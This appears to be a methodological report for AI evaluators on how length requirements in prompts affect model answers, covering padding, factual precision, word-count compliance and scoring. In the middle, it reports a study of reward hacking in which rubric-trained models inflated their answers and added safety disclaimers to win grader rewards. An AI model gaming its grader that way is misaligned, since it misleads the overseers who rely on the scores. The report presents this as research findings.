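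These shares are a poor guide to current models. The questions were mostly factual with short answers, and the models included Llama 2 and Phi-3, which produced a lot of irrelevant text. The categories are more useful than the percentages, because an evaluator can use them to label what the detailed answers added in twenty pairs of default and detailed answers from the pilot. People should probably do the labelling or at least check it, since GPT-4o did poorly when Poddar and colleagues tried to automate it. The human annotators also often disagreed about what was redundant.

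Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured padding more directly in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. The prompts cover simple facts, one-line coding tasks and messages too vague to act on, such as "help". Each comes with a minimal sufficient answer, and a model's score on a prompt is the number of characters its reply runs beyond the length of that answer.

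The 76 models, all from 2025 or earlier, differed in which kinds of task they padded most. Grok 4 Fast typically wrote 153.5 extra characters on factual questions but only 1.5 on coding tasks, while GPT-4.1 mini typically wrote 42 on factual questions and 155 on coding tasks. The extra text was mostly context and caveats on factual questions, and headings, explanations or repeated code on coding tasks. When the message was vague, many models offered general help when a short request for clarification would have been enough. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model than most of the others, padded least overall. A long default answer is therefore poor evidence that a model knows more, and a model's padding on one kind of task doesn't predict its padding on another.

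YapBench uses prompts where almost any addition is unnecessary. When a question calls for a long answer, additions may be useful, but they may also be less reliable. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reliability by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects in around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They split each answer into facts and checked them against Wikipedia, then Google. Between 100 and 500 words, precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% for the biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% for the other subjects.

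Those averages include the reliable facts that a short answer would have contained anyway. If the number of facts grew in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the facts added as the biographies grew from 100 to 500 words were correct. About one added fact in ten was therefore wrong, compared with one in eighteen in the short version.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues also tested three explanations for the decline. One was that early mistakes lead to later ones, but when they put a false first sentence into the biographies, precision in the rest of the text stayed almost the same. Another was that models become less accurate after producing a lot of text, but when they varied the length of an opening section, precision in a later 200-word section on the person's career stayed at about 92.5%.

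Their third explanation, which they call facts exhaustion, is that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to draw on less reliable knowledge. To test it, they compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts, covering the same topics equally in both versions. Spreading the words over two topics raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. This supports facts exhaustion, but the test didn't measure the model's knowledge directly, and the study covered only one 2024 model. In practice, a long answer is safer on a broad question, such as how a hospital should prepare for a power cut, than on a narrow one where the model has little knowledge.

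The study didn't measure completeness, so it can't show whether readers needed the added facts. Rubrics specify what a reader needs, but a model can learn to satisfy them in ways that make its answers worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on medical and scientific questions. Each model wrote many answers, an AI grader set a reward for each answer by checking it against a rubric, and the model learned to write more of the kind that earned high rewards.

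During a medical training run with a reliable grader, average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the rubric weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms", and about 9% was on criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. The trained model met 42.5% of the first kind by weight, up from 27.6%, while its result on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to nearly any medical answer without knowing more medicine. Its result on those rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

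Mahmoud and colleagues then had three leading AI models compare answers from before and after training. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

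The mark for correctness may have fallen because the answers were longer, even if their individual claims were just as reliable. The scale counted errors, with the lowest mark for five or more, so a long answer would do worse than a short one with the same error rate. A separate analysis of the claims fits this explanation. When answers to a prompt met more presence criteria, they tended to contain more claims and more wrong ones, but the share of wrong claims barely changed. For a patient, the number of errors may matter more than the share, because one wrong dose can do harm even if the rest of the answer is correct.

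On HealthBench questions, which the model hadn't trained on, the effects were smaller. Answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the main set. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that all these links between length, rubric scores and errors are correlations. Training also changes a model's weights, whereas a length instruction doesn't, so the study can't show what a detailed prompt would do. It does show that a rubric that mostly lists things to include can lead graders to reward a longer answer they would reject without the rubric.

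### Few tests of a minimum word count

Very few experiments have tested what "write at least N words" does to content. Zhao and colleagues asked for detail without giving a number, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked for "around" a number of words, which is a target rather than a minimum. In the training study, answers grew longer without any request for length.

*LIFEBench* (2025) comes closer by scoring the quality of texts that models wrote to different requested lengths. In the most common pattern, quality was poor at very short lengths, peaked at around 512 or 1,024 words, and then declined slightly, typically by less than one point. However, a well-written 1,000-word text can still leave out an essential fact, so writing quality doesn't measure completeness.

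*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) studied minimum word counts, but only their effect on length. It found that a minimum close to the number of words OpenAI's o4-mini would have written anyway often did not make its answers longer.

A minimum length well above a model's default will probably add some required content, some padding and some errors, in proportions that are unknown for most models and tasks. It may also work less well than a request for detail, because a model can meet a minimum with any text. An evaluator who plans to set a minimum should include it in the pilot as an extra prompt and compare it with a request for detail that produces answers of similar length.

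## Writing the length requirement and checking that models met it

An evaluator who decides to mention length still has to choose the wording and check the answers. Models follow some kinds of length requirement much better than others, and rephrasing a requirement can change which model complies best.

### Ways to ask for a length

| Form | Example for the hospital question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
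| Minimum | "Write at least 900 words." | Asks nothing of a model that already writes more |
| Maximum | "Write at most 900 words." | A 100-word answer complies |
| Exact number | "Write exactly 900 words." | Models rarely hit it, and few readers need it |
| Range | "Write 800 to 1,000 words." | The evaluator has to justify two numbers |
| Descriptive word | "Write a detailed plan." | Models interpret it differently |
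| List of parts | "Cover power, medicines, staffing and patients at home." | Gives away some of the rubric |

A range in the prompt is usually better than an exact number because it specifies how much deviation is acceptable. With an exact number, the evaluator has to decide afterwards whether a response is close enough to the target, perhaps already knowing which model wrote it.

A word such as "detailed" suits an evaluator who wants a thorough answer of any length. But it gives the evaluator no specific length to check, and models respond to it differently, as Zhao and colleagues' clinical pilot showed.

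The wording of a length requirement affects how often models meet it, even when the requirement itself stays the same. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words to 100 short questions. In their main analysis of eleven models, answers had the right length 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", 39.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than N words", and 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

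Negative wording can't be the whole explanation, because "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain version. In a further test of nine models, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7% and the plain version scored 54.9%, although neither contains a negative.

The phrasing also changed how the models ranked. With "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of the model pairs that had a clear order under both phrasings reversed order, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth.

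These targets are tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence about 900-word answers, where a miss by one word wouldn't matter. Still, there is no harm in using a short, positive instruction with the number near the start and giving it to every model. Trying a second phrasing in the pilot will show whether compliance depends on the wording.

The instruction should also name a unit that readers use. *Length Value Model* (2026) repeated an existing length test with limits in tokens instead of words, and warned that the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so 1,000 tokens can be a different amount of text for each model.

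### How closely models follow a word count

*LIFEBench* tests how closely models follow length requirements. It has 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, which involve answering questions, summarizing, reasoning and creative writing. Each task comes with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and each length is stated in three ways, as "equal to", "at most" and "at least". That makes 10,800 prompts, which the researchers gave to 26 models.

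They measured compliance in two ways:

Length Deviation = (actual length − requested length) ÷ requested length

Length Score = 100 × e^(5 × Length Deviation) if the answer is too short

Length Score = 100 × e^(−2 × Length Deviation) otherwise

Here e is about 2.718. These versions of the Length Score apply to "equal to", and the other two instructions have their own. For a request for 2,000 words, the formulas give:

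| Words written | Length Deviation | Length Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −50% | 8 |
| 1,500 | −25% | 29 |
| 1,900 | −5% | 78 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100 |
| 2,100 | +5% | 90 |
| 2,500 | +25% | 61 |
| 4,000 | +100% | 14 |

With the first formula, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If one answer is 25% too short and another is 25% too long, their average deviation is zero, although both missed the target. The second formula avoids this problem and gives them an average Length Score of 45.

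A shortfall lowers the score as much as an excess two and a half times its size, so for a 2,000-word target, 1,500 words and 3,250 words both score 29. The researchers penalize shortfalls more because a reader can delete surplus text but can't restore missing text. That reasoning makes more sense for a first draft than for a form that rejects anything over its limit. The score also drops quickly near the target. An answer 14% too short gets 50, so a score of 50 can mean a fairly small miss.

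On "equal to", 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. They did much better on the looser instructions, as these four show:

| Model | Equal to | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |

All but one of the 26 models scored higher on "at most" requirements than on "at least" requirements. This doesn't prove that models are better at brevity, because the averages include many requirements that almost any answer meets. A 300-word answer, for example, satisfies both "at most 8,192 words" and "at least 16 words". Only low maximums and high minimums test a model, so evaluators need compliance figures for the length they plan to require.

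Models had the most trouble with requests for long responses. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored over 40 on "equal to" requirements. Some models stopped early or refused to write so much, and at 8,192 words, more than 10% of responses on average were of this kind. Compliance also tended to fall when the prompt contained a long document. In a separate test, 21 of the 26 models did markedly worse as the input grew.

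Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. Zhan and colleagues tested more recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that they still had difficulty meeting exact counts in very short answers, although GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off.

Length Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *LARFT* (2026) describes the score as the percentage of answers within an acceptable distance of the target, which differs from the formula above. It also uses only targets under 4,000 words, which leaves out the hardest part of the test.

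### A 3,000-word maximum on current models

The best recent evidence on long answers comes from *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test of military planning. *MA-Bench* gave twenty models a packet of ten to twelve documents and asked for a planning brief with twelve sections. The prompt limited the brief to 3,000 words and said that any text beyond this would be discarded before grading. It also advised covering every section before adding depth to any one.

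Many models went over the limit anyway:

| Model | Mean words before the cut | Briefs over 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 10 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |

The twenty models exceeded the limit in 289 of 660 briefs (44%), though seven of them never did. This looks much worse than the "at most" scores from *LIFEBench*, probably because this limit was well below what many models would otherwise have written. Without it, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words.

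The researchers also ran all twenty models on the same prompt without the passage about length, which lets them measure how the maximum affected scores. They didn't test a minimum, so their results can't show whether the models that exceeded the maximum would also meet a high minimum.

With a cut-off, the grader never reads more than 3,000 words from any model, and this is fair as long as the prompt announces the cut-off. But it always removes the end of the answer, so a brief that follows the order of the twelve sections loses its proposed objectives first, however good they were. Claude Opus 5 lost at least 650 words per brief on average, while GPT-6 Astra left about 670 of its permitted words unused, so both models may have planned their space badly.

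### Setting a minimum

The minimum length should be based on the task. If there is no real specification to copy, the evaluator can have an expert write one full answer and count its words, or estimate how many words the rubric's criteria need. The hospital rubric's 20 criteria would need around 900 words, at about 45 words each.

The evaluator should then check that the minimum is longer than nearly all of the model's default answers, not just longer than their average. A model that averages 300 words may write more than 400 in one run out of ten, and a minimum of 400 would have no effect in those runs.

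Any single length requirement is still a guess, so it helps to try several on the tuning questions, say 600, 900 and 1,400 words. If completeness rises from 600 to 900 but not from 900 to 1,400, then a requirement of 900 words is enough and produces less padding. But if the answers stay at about 900 words even when the prompt asks for 1,400, the comparison doesn't show whether longer answers would be more complete.

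*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* claims that a minimum length near a model's default often changes little, but it gives weak evidence for this.

Google DeepMind researchers started with 100 questions such as "How to cook an omelette?" A Gemini model made small edits to each prompt by adding, removing or replacing one idea, and the model under test answered the edited version. A program recorded a success if the answer had fewer than 50 words. A language model used about 2,500 edits to write a list of strategies that worked and strategies that didn't. It revised the list over five rounds, using cases where the list had led to wrong predictions.

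The claim about minimums comes from the list for OpenAI's o4-mini, which also recommends very high minimums to get longer answers. The test couldn't have supported either, because it counted an answer as a success only if it had fewer than 50 words. An answer that grew from 300 to 900 words failed, and so did one that stayed at 300. The lists for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro treat minimums in general as ineffective, which makes sense under that definition of success. The claim about o4-mini may be true, but it is a language model's explanation of results from a test that didn't measure it. A pilot with three different minimums would be better evidence.

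### Asking for parts as well as words

If the answer has to include certain topics, the prompt can list them. Checking for those topics is more useful than checking a word count, but models may still leave some out.

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, used three prompts to test whether models do everything a prompt asks. GPT-4o missed two of the five topics in a question about quantum mechanics. When asked for at least eight challenges in AI alignment, it gave five. When asked for a 1,000-word essay, it wrote 326 words, and a DeepSeek model wrote 130.

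Adding an instruction to be as detailed, exhaustive and long as possible lengthened the essays to 988 words for GPT-4o and 712 for DeepSeek. But GPT-4o's list of challenges shrank from 299 words to 269, so a general request for length can fail even when the model has obviously left items out.

The test is too small to show how often this happens, and both models are now old. When Ma and Liu added the instruction, they also raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. They report topic coverage only for the first set of answers, so it is unclear whether the longer answers covered the topics missing from the first set.

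Models are also less likely to follow every instruction when the list is long. If a model follows each of ten instructions 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all ten only about 35% of the time. Ma and Liu cite earlier research in which GPT-4o followed all ten only about 15% of the time.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models for short essays that followed between 10 and 160 rules, always including a word-count range. By 80 rules, none of the models produced an essay that followed every rule. This doesn't show how often essays missed the word count, because breaking any rule counted as a failure. But models are probably more likely to meet a length requirement when the prompt makes few other demands. Four broad topics are therefore better than twenty narrow ones, which would also reveal most of the rubric.

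### Settings outside the prompt

Some developers offer a verbosity setting that makes answers shorter or longer without changing the prompt. OpenAI added one with low, medium and high levels when it released GPT-5 in 2025. The setting is convenient for testing one company's models, but "medium" doesn't correspond to a fixed number of words, and another company may not offer an equivalent. For a comparison across companies, it is simpler to leave the setting at its default, record it, and put the length requirement in the prompt.

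Reasoning effort can change the length of the visible answer as well as the amount of hidden reasoning. Under MA-Bench's 3,000-word limit, Claude Sonnet 5's briefs averaged 1,584 words at low effort and 2,321 at high effort. GPT-6 Astra's average rose only from 2,260 to 2,375. An evaluator who changes the effort and the length requirement together can't tell which one made the answers longer.

Reasoning may also improve compliance. In a *LIFEBench* case study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted its answer in its reasoning, counted the words and revised the draft if the length was wrong. This helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones.

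The token limit should be high enough that it never cuts off a response. In English, 900 words take roughly 1,200 tokens, but if the limit also covers hidden reasoning, a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens needs more than 11,000. *LIFEBench* gave each model 65,536 tokens, or the model's maximum if that was lower.

### How much length varies between runs

A model that meets the requirement once may miss it the next time. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, ran each prompt five times and calculated:

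standard deviation = √(average of (length − mean length)²)

variation coefficient = standard deviation ÷ mean length

mean length accuracy = 1 − |mean length − requested length| ÷ requested length, with a minimum of zero

Suppose a model answers the hospital question five times under a 900-word minimum and writes 880, 910, 940, 600 and 920 words. The mean is 850, the standard deviation about 126 and the variation coefficient 15%. The mean length accuracy is 94%, even though two of the five answers missed the minimum, one of them by a third. For a minimum or maximum, the share of answers that comply is more informative than the average.

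A model can write texts of consistent length and still miss the length requirement. He and colleagues asked for stories with 100 sections and about 20,000 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's variation coefficient was only 1.9% because it wrote about 176 words every time, the sort of result they call "pseudo-stability". LongWriter-8B, a model trained for long texts, averaged 6,320 words with a standard deviation of 2,866.

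Many answers ended early, sometimes with a friendly closing remark. Others skipped from the first few sections to the last one or became repetitive. These models are out of date, and few evaluations ask for 20,000 words, but current models' answers still vary in length. Claude Opus 5's planning briefs ranged from 2,846 to 7,069 words under the same 3,000-word limit, although some of that variation comes from differences between the ten scenarios.

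### Checking the answers

The evaluator should count the words with the same program for every model, using only the visible answer. Asking the models to count doesn't work. In *LIFEBench*, GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the word count the instruction had asked for even when its answer had a different length.

Programs also differ in what they treat as a word. Many split the text at spaces, so a dash at the start of a bullet point counts as a word. An answer with 60 such bullet points can pass a 900-word minimum with 840 real words. Removing formatting symbols before counting avoids this.

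For each model, the results should give the median length, the range that contains most answers and the share of answers that met the requirement, alongside the model's default length. If two models write 300 words by default, and a 900-word minimum raises one to 920 words and the other to 450, comparing their scores measures compliance more than what they could add in 900 words.

A normal word count can still hide other problems:

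- **Truncation:** The evaluator should record token limits, content filters and any cut-off applied before grading as separate causes.
- **Repetition:** A model can reach a minimum by writing the same thing twice. A program can flag answers in which many ten-word sequences occur more than once, and a person can then read them. Some repeated phrases are legitimate, such as a standard heading for each section.
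- **Refusals:** Besides declining the topic, a model may claim that it can't write so much, or give an outline and offer to continue.
- **Missing parts:** If the prompt listed topics, someone should check that each one has real content as well as a heading.

The text of a response doesn't always show why it was cut off. A content filter ended nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 planning briefs mid-sentence, without a refusal message. Someone reading only those briefs might have blamed a token limit.

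### What to do with answers that miss the requirement

Comparing only the answers that met the length requirement can bias the results, because models don't miss the requirement at random. They may be more likely to write too little on questions they know little about, and then dropping the short answers removes their worst results.

Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions under a 900-word minimum. A always complies, while B falls short on 40 questions.

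| Questions | A's mean score | B's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 on which B complied | 82% | 80% |
| The 40 on which B fell short | 52% | 45% |
| All 100 | 70% | 66% |

A does better on both groups of questions. But if the evaluator drops B's 40 short answers and keeps all of A's, B appears to win by 80% to 70%. If the evaluator drops the same 40 questions for both models, A scores higher again, but the comparison then covers only the questions where B's answers were long enough.

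MA-Bench shows how much excluding answers can change a score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues kept Claude Fable 5.1's nine filtered briefs and graded whatever text they contained, and the model scored 0.428, placing eleventh out of twenty. Without those briefs, it would have scored 0.510 and placed fourth, but its average would have covered nine scenarios instead of ten, because the filter had stopped every brief on one of them. These briefs were refusals rather than length failures, but dropping answers that are too short has the same effect. By contrast, *LIFEBench* excluded only empty answers, which made up about 0.1% of each model's total and could hardly have changed an average.

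The main result should therefore include every answer as the model delivered it, with the compliance rate beside it. A separate score for only the compliant answers can also be useful if it is clearly labeled as such. When the length is part of the task, as with a one-page briefing, the evaluator should decide before the test how many points to deduct for a violation.

If, however, the evaluator's own token limit cut an answer off or the connection failed, the run didn't test the model properly, so the evaluator should fix the fault and repeat the run. The same rule has to apply to every model, including those whose truncated answers scored well.

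Rerunning a prompt until the model writes enough is a form of elicitation, since it gives the model extra attempts. That is acceptable when the goal is to find the best possible answer, if every model gets the same number of attempts and the report states that number. If most answers are still too short, the evaluator should go back to the tuning questions and change the instruction before using the final set.

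## When a maximum length lowers or raises performance

A maximum length limits how much of a rubric an answer can cover. It can also change scores on questions with one right answer, such as a sum, even though the answer itself fits within any limit. The limit may lower the score by cutting working the model needs, or raise it by cutting elaboration in which the model would have made a mistake.

### Why writing less can hurt or help

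A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A model calculating how much fuel a hospital generator burns in three days can write down the hourly rate, 20 litres, and use that figure in the next line. If it has to give the total immediately, it has no written steps to build on.

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried 31 prompts on standard sets of maths problems. They used either a whole set or a random sample, so they didn't favour problems that a particular model found hard. On 500 problems from one set, three of the models got these results, with average tokens in brackets:

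| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only give the final answer." | 42% (10) | 48% (8) | 43% (20) |
| "Only use bullet points." | 75% (185) | 76% (167) | 70% (194) |
| "Be concise." | 80% (415) | 78% (227) | 77% (443) |
| "Think step-by-step." | 81% (586) | 81% (324) | 74% (552) |

Leaving out the working lowered every model's score by more than 30 points, but asking for concise working made little difference. Llama 3.3 70B solved 11 more of the 500 problems with "Be concise", which could easily be chance.

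Lee and colleagues propose that each question has a "token complexity" for each model, and that the model answers correctly if and only if it writes at least that many tokens. For one sample question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens. The best threshold for each question correctly sorted about 90% to 97% of answers into right and wrong, depending on the model and the problem set. This overstates the rule's accuracy, because they chose each threshold using the same answers it then sorted. Questions that a model always or never solves also raise the figure, because they fit the rule automatically.

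A hard token cap can lower scores more than a request for brevity. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (Baral, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on competition maths. The model scored 69.4% without a cap, 61.9% with a cap of 400 tokens and 41.9% with a cap of 100. On the section with the most multi-step arithmetic, its score fell from 57.4% at 400 tokens to 22.9% at 100. Some of these losses may have come from answers that broke off before the final number. The uncapped score also covers about 50 more questions than the capped ones.

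Extra text can hurt performance, which token complexity alone doesn't explain. A model can reach the right result and then abandon it, or make a mistake in an added step. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy didn't rise steadily with output length in three models trained to reason. Each model's most common answer over repeated runs kept improving as outputs got longer, but individual runs also varied more around that answer, so a single long run could still be wrong. A shorter length may therefore work best when an evaluator runs each question once, and a longer one when the evaluator takes the most common of many answers.

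A maximum length can lower a model's score even when reasoning at length hasn't helped it. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4 scored 78.9% with about 380 tokens per answer, while a version trained to reason at length scored 72.2% with about 6,070. Capping the reasoning version at 1,024 tokens lowered its score to 53.5%, because it had learned to solve problems through long exploration and the cap stopped it partway.

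### Limits on answers, on reasoning and on text between actions

An older chat model works through a maths problem in its visible answer, so an instruction such as "Answer in 50 words" also limits the working. A current reasoning model can do its working in hidden text first, so the same instruction may shorten only the explanation. OpenAI's separate settings for verbosity and reasoning effort reflect this distinction.

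A limit on the final answer can still make that answer less accurate. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions, some of which treated satirical news stories as true. Instructions such as "Answer the question briefly" significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 models, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity leaves too little room to explain why a claim is false. For example, a model asked which country will send troops to guard French institutions after an election can name a country in one word, but it needs at least a sentence to correct the false premise.

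An agent is a model that works through a task by using tools. Between actions, it also writes text, such as notes on what a file contains and what it plans to do next. These notes can help it work out its next action, and they stay available for later steps.

*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026) tried to separate these benefits on 100 computer tasks. An agent that didn't describe what it saw on screen completed 64. When it wrote descriptions that the researchers then deleted, it completed 74, and when they kept the descriptions, it completed 82. The gain from writing the descriptions could be chance (p = 0.12), but the gain from keeping them was statistically significant (p = 0.039). Keeping them did more than aid memory, because in eight of the ten tasks that the agent completed only when its descriptions remained, it already had the necessary information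 at the step that succeeded.

Asking a model to write more between actions can lower its performance. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* advises developers not to ask its coding models before GPT-5.3-Codex for plans or status updates during the work, because this can make the model stop before it has finished. Developers can prompt for such updates from GPT-5.3-Codex onwards.

An evaluator should therefore specify which text a maximum covers, since "be brief" could apply to all of it. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications* describes a more precise approach in the coding tool Cursor, which keeps status messages short but allows detailed code.

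### The length limit in Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic found that a length limit had made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

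Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and found no regression on the evaluations it chose. It released the new prompt on April 16. While investigating user complaints, it removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and this time it ran a wider range of evaluations. On one of them, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each did 3% worse with the length limit in place. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

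The 3% is a rough figure. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, say how many others it ran, or say whether it means percentage points. The more evaluations a company runs, the more likely one of them is to show a drop by chance. A drop in both models makes chance less likely, but the models are closely related and were tested on the same evaluation. It's also unclear from the account whether the 25-word limit or the 100-word limit caused the drop. For a coding agent, the 25-word limit seems the more likely cause, because it had no exception for harder tasks and applied while the agent was still working.

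Users' complaints don't help measure the effect of the length limit, because they began in early March, before Anthropic added it. Anthropic had already made two other changes. On March 4, it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, after tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits. It reversed that decision on April 7 after users objected. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's tests of the length limit, unlike those of the effort change, had missed the drop in performance.

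One way a test can miss a loss like this is by having too few tasks. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks without a length limit and 77% with one. An evaluator would need about 2,900 independent tasks per prompt version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same tasks with both prompts reduces that number, but 100 tasks are still far too few.

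The tests may also leave out the tasks that a limit affects. If a limit lowers success by 30 points on the hardest tenth of tasks and has no effect on the rest, the average loss is 3 points. A test of only the easier tasks will show no loss, however many it includes. To find out whether a maximum is harmless, an evaluator should include long and difficult tasks and report the results for those tasks separately.

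Anthropic plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. If a change might reduce performance, it will release that change more gradually. By July, it had cut more than 80% of the prompt for newer models with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations", according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). That suggests newer models need fewer instructions, but Anthropic had also seen no loss in its first tests of the length limit.

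### A study in which shorter answers did better

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) reports a large effect in the opposite direction. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Seven of the models then answered those 115 problems under different prompts. The control used the original prompt. The brief version asked for fewer than 50 words on maths problems, ten words or fewer on reading questions, and a letter with one sentence of explanation on multiple-choice questions.

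The four large models improved from 40.2% to 66.5% with the brief prompts, and the three small models slipped from 84.4% to 81.3%. The small models' lead therefore shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. The results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Selected problems | Small models' lead, control | Small models' lead, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
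| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and maths) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

A negative number means that the large models scored higher. Hakim argues that they already had the ability, but that elaborating too much masked it. They scored 61.7% with a third prompt, which asked for the answer alone. That is lower than with the brief prompts, so writing out some working seems to have helped.

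### How much of the gain comes from the selection

Hakim chose the 115 problems because the large models had done badly on them, which makes some improvement likely under almost any new prompt. Suppose a model is given 1,000 problems. It always solves 700, never solves 100, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 200, depending on the prompt's wording. It scores about 80% with any prompt. If an evaluator collects the 200 or so problems it failed, about 100 will be ones it never solves and about 100 will be ones it failed because of the wording. With a new prompt, it solves about 50 of that second group. Its score on the selected problems rises from 0% to about 25%, although the new prompt is no better than the old one.

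The control in Hakim's experiment doesn't remove this effect. The models always produced the most probable next token, so repeating the original prompt should mostly reproduce the original failures. A better control would reword the prompt without limiting length.

Selection probably doesn't explain all of the large models' gain. Hakim picked problems on which the small models had done well, so selection should also have lowered their scores, but they lost only 3.1 points. Still, the choice of models may have added to that gain. Hakim acknowledges choosing large models partly because they seemed more prone to overelaboration, and calls the reduction in the gap an upper-bound estimate.

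The other 1,370 problems were not tested with the brief prompts. If the large models' scores on those problems stayed the same, a gain of 26.3 points on 115 problems would raise their overall score by about 2 points. A loss of 2.2 points on the other problems would cancel that gain. Lee and colleagues' maths results show that changes of this size are realistic. On one set of unselected problems, "Be concise" changed five models' scores by between −2.6 and +2.2 points compared with "Think step-by-step".

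The two reversals are based on only 13 problems from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU-STEM. On GSM8K, the large models' lead of 7.7 points is equivalent to one problem.

The prompts also differed in more than length. On multiple-choice questions, the control ended with only "Answer:", while the brief version asked for a letter. The program that scored the answers looked for a letter and marked the answer wrong if it found none. Hakim checked 200 random responses and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. But errors that are rare overall could be much more common among problems selected because large models had failed them.

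Truncation is another possible cause. The models could write at most 512 tokens, and Hakim doesn't report how many answers reached that limit. The large models' median control answer was 197 tokens, so most answers probably finished, but a few long ones may have been cut off before their conclusions.

The BoolQ comparison didn't test a stricter limit. The control already asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the brief version asked for yes or no "and why" in ten words, so the brief version allowed more text than the control. This difference suggests a simpler explanation for the result than Hakim's claim that reading questions need elaboration.

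Hakim also groups the models inconsistently. The threshold for large models is 70 billion parameters, but two of the four models classed as large have 32 billion and 67 billion. The main text and the appendix list different versions of two of the seven models. All seven date from 2023 or 2024, before hidden reasoning separate from the answer became standard, so a word limit probably restricted their reasoning as well as their answers.

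The study shows that changing the prompt can greatly alter some models' results on some questions, but not that a maximum length improves large models' performance in general or would change their ranking on a full benchmark. An evaluator could test both claims by running every model on all 1,485 problems with each prompt. To study only the problems where large models struggle, the evaluator could select them using one prompt wording, then use new wordings to compare answers with and without a length limit.

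### Shorter reasoning and earlier stopping

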